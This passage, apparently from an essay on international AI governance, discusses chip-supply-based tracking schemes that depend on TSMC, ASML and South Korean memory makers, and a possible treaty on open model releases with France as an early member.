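Checks that rely on chips would have to involve other governments from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten base their tracking scheme on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and two of the three makers of the necessary memory are South Korean. Taiwan's role would be especially awkward for Beijing, which does not recognise its government.

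A rule on open releases could begin with two states, because inspectors would only have to download the models. Few other countries have developers near the frontier. France, home to Mistral, would be an obvious early member, and it would be easier to recruit before a French company had a model that the rule would restrict.
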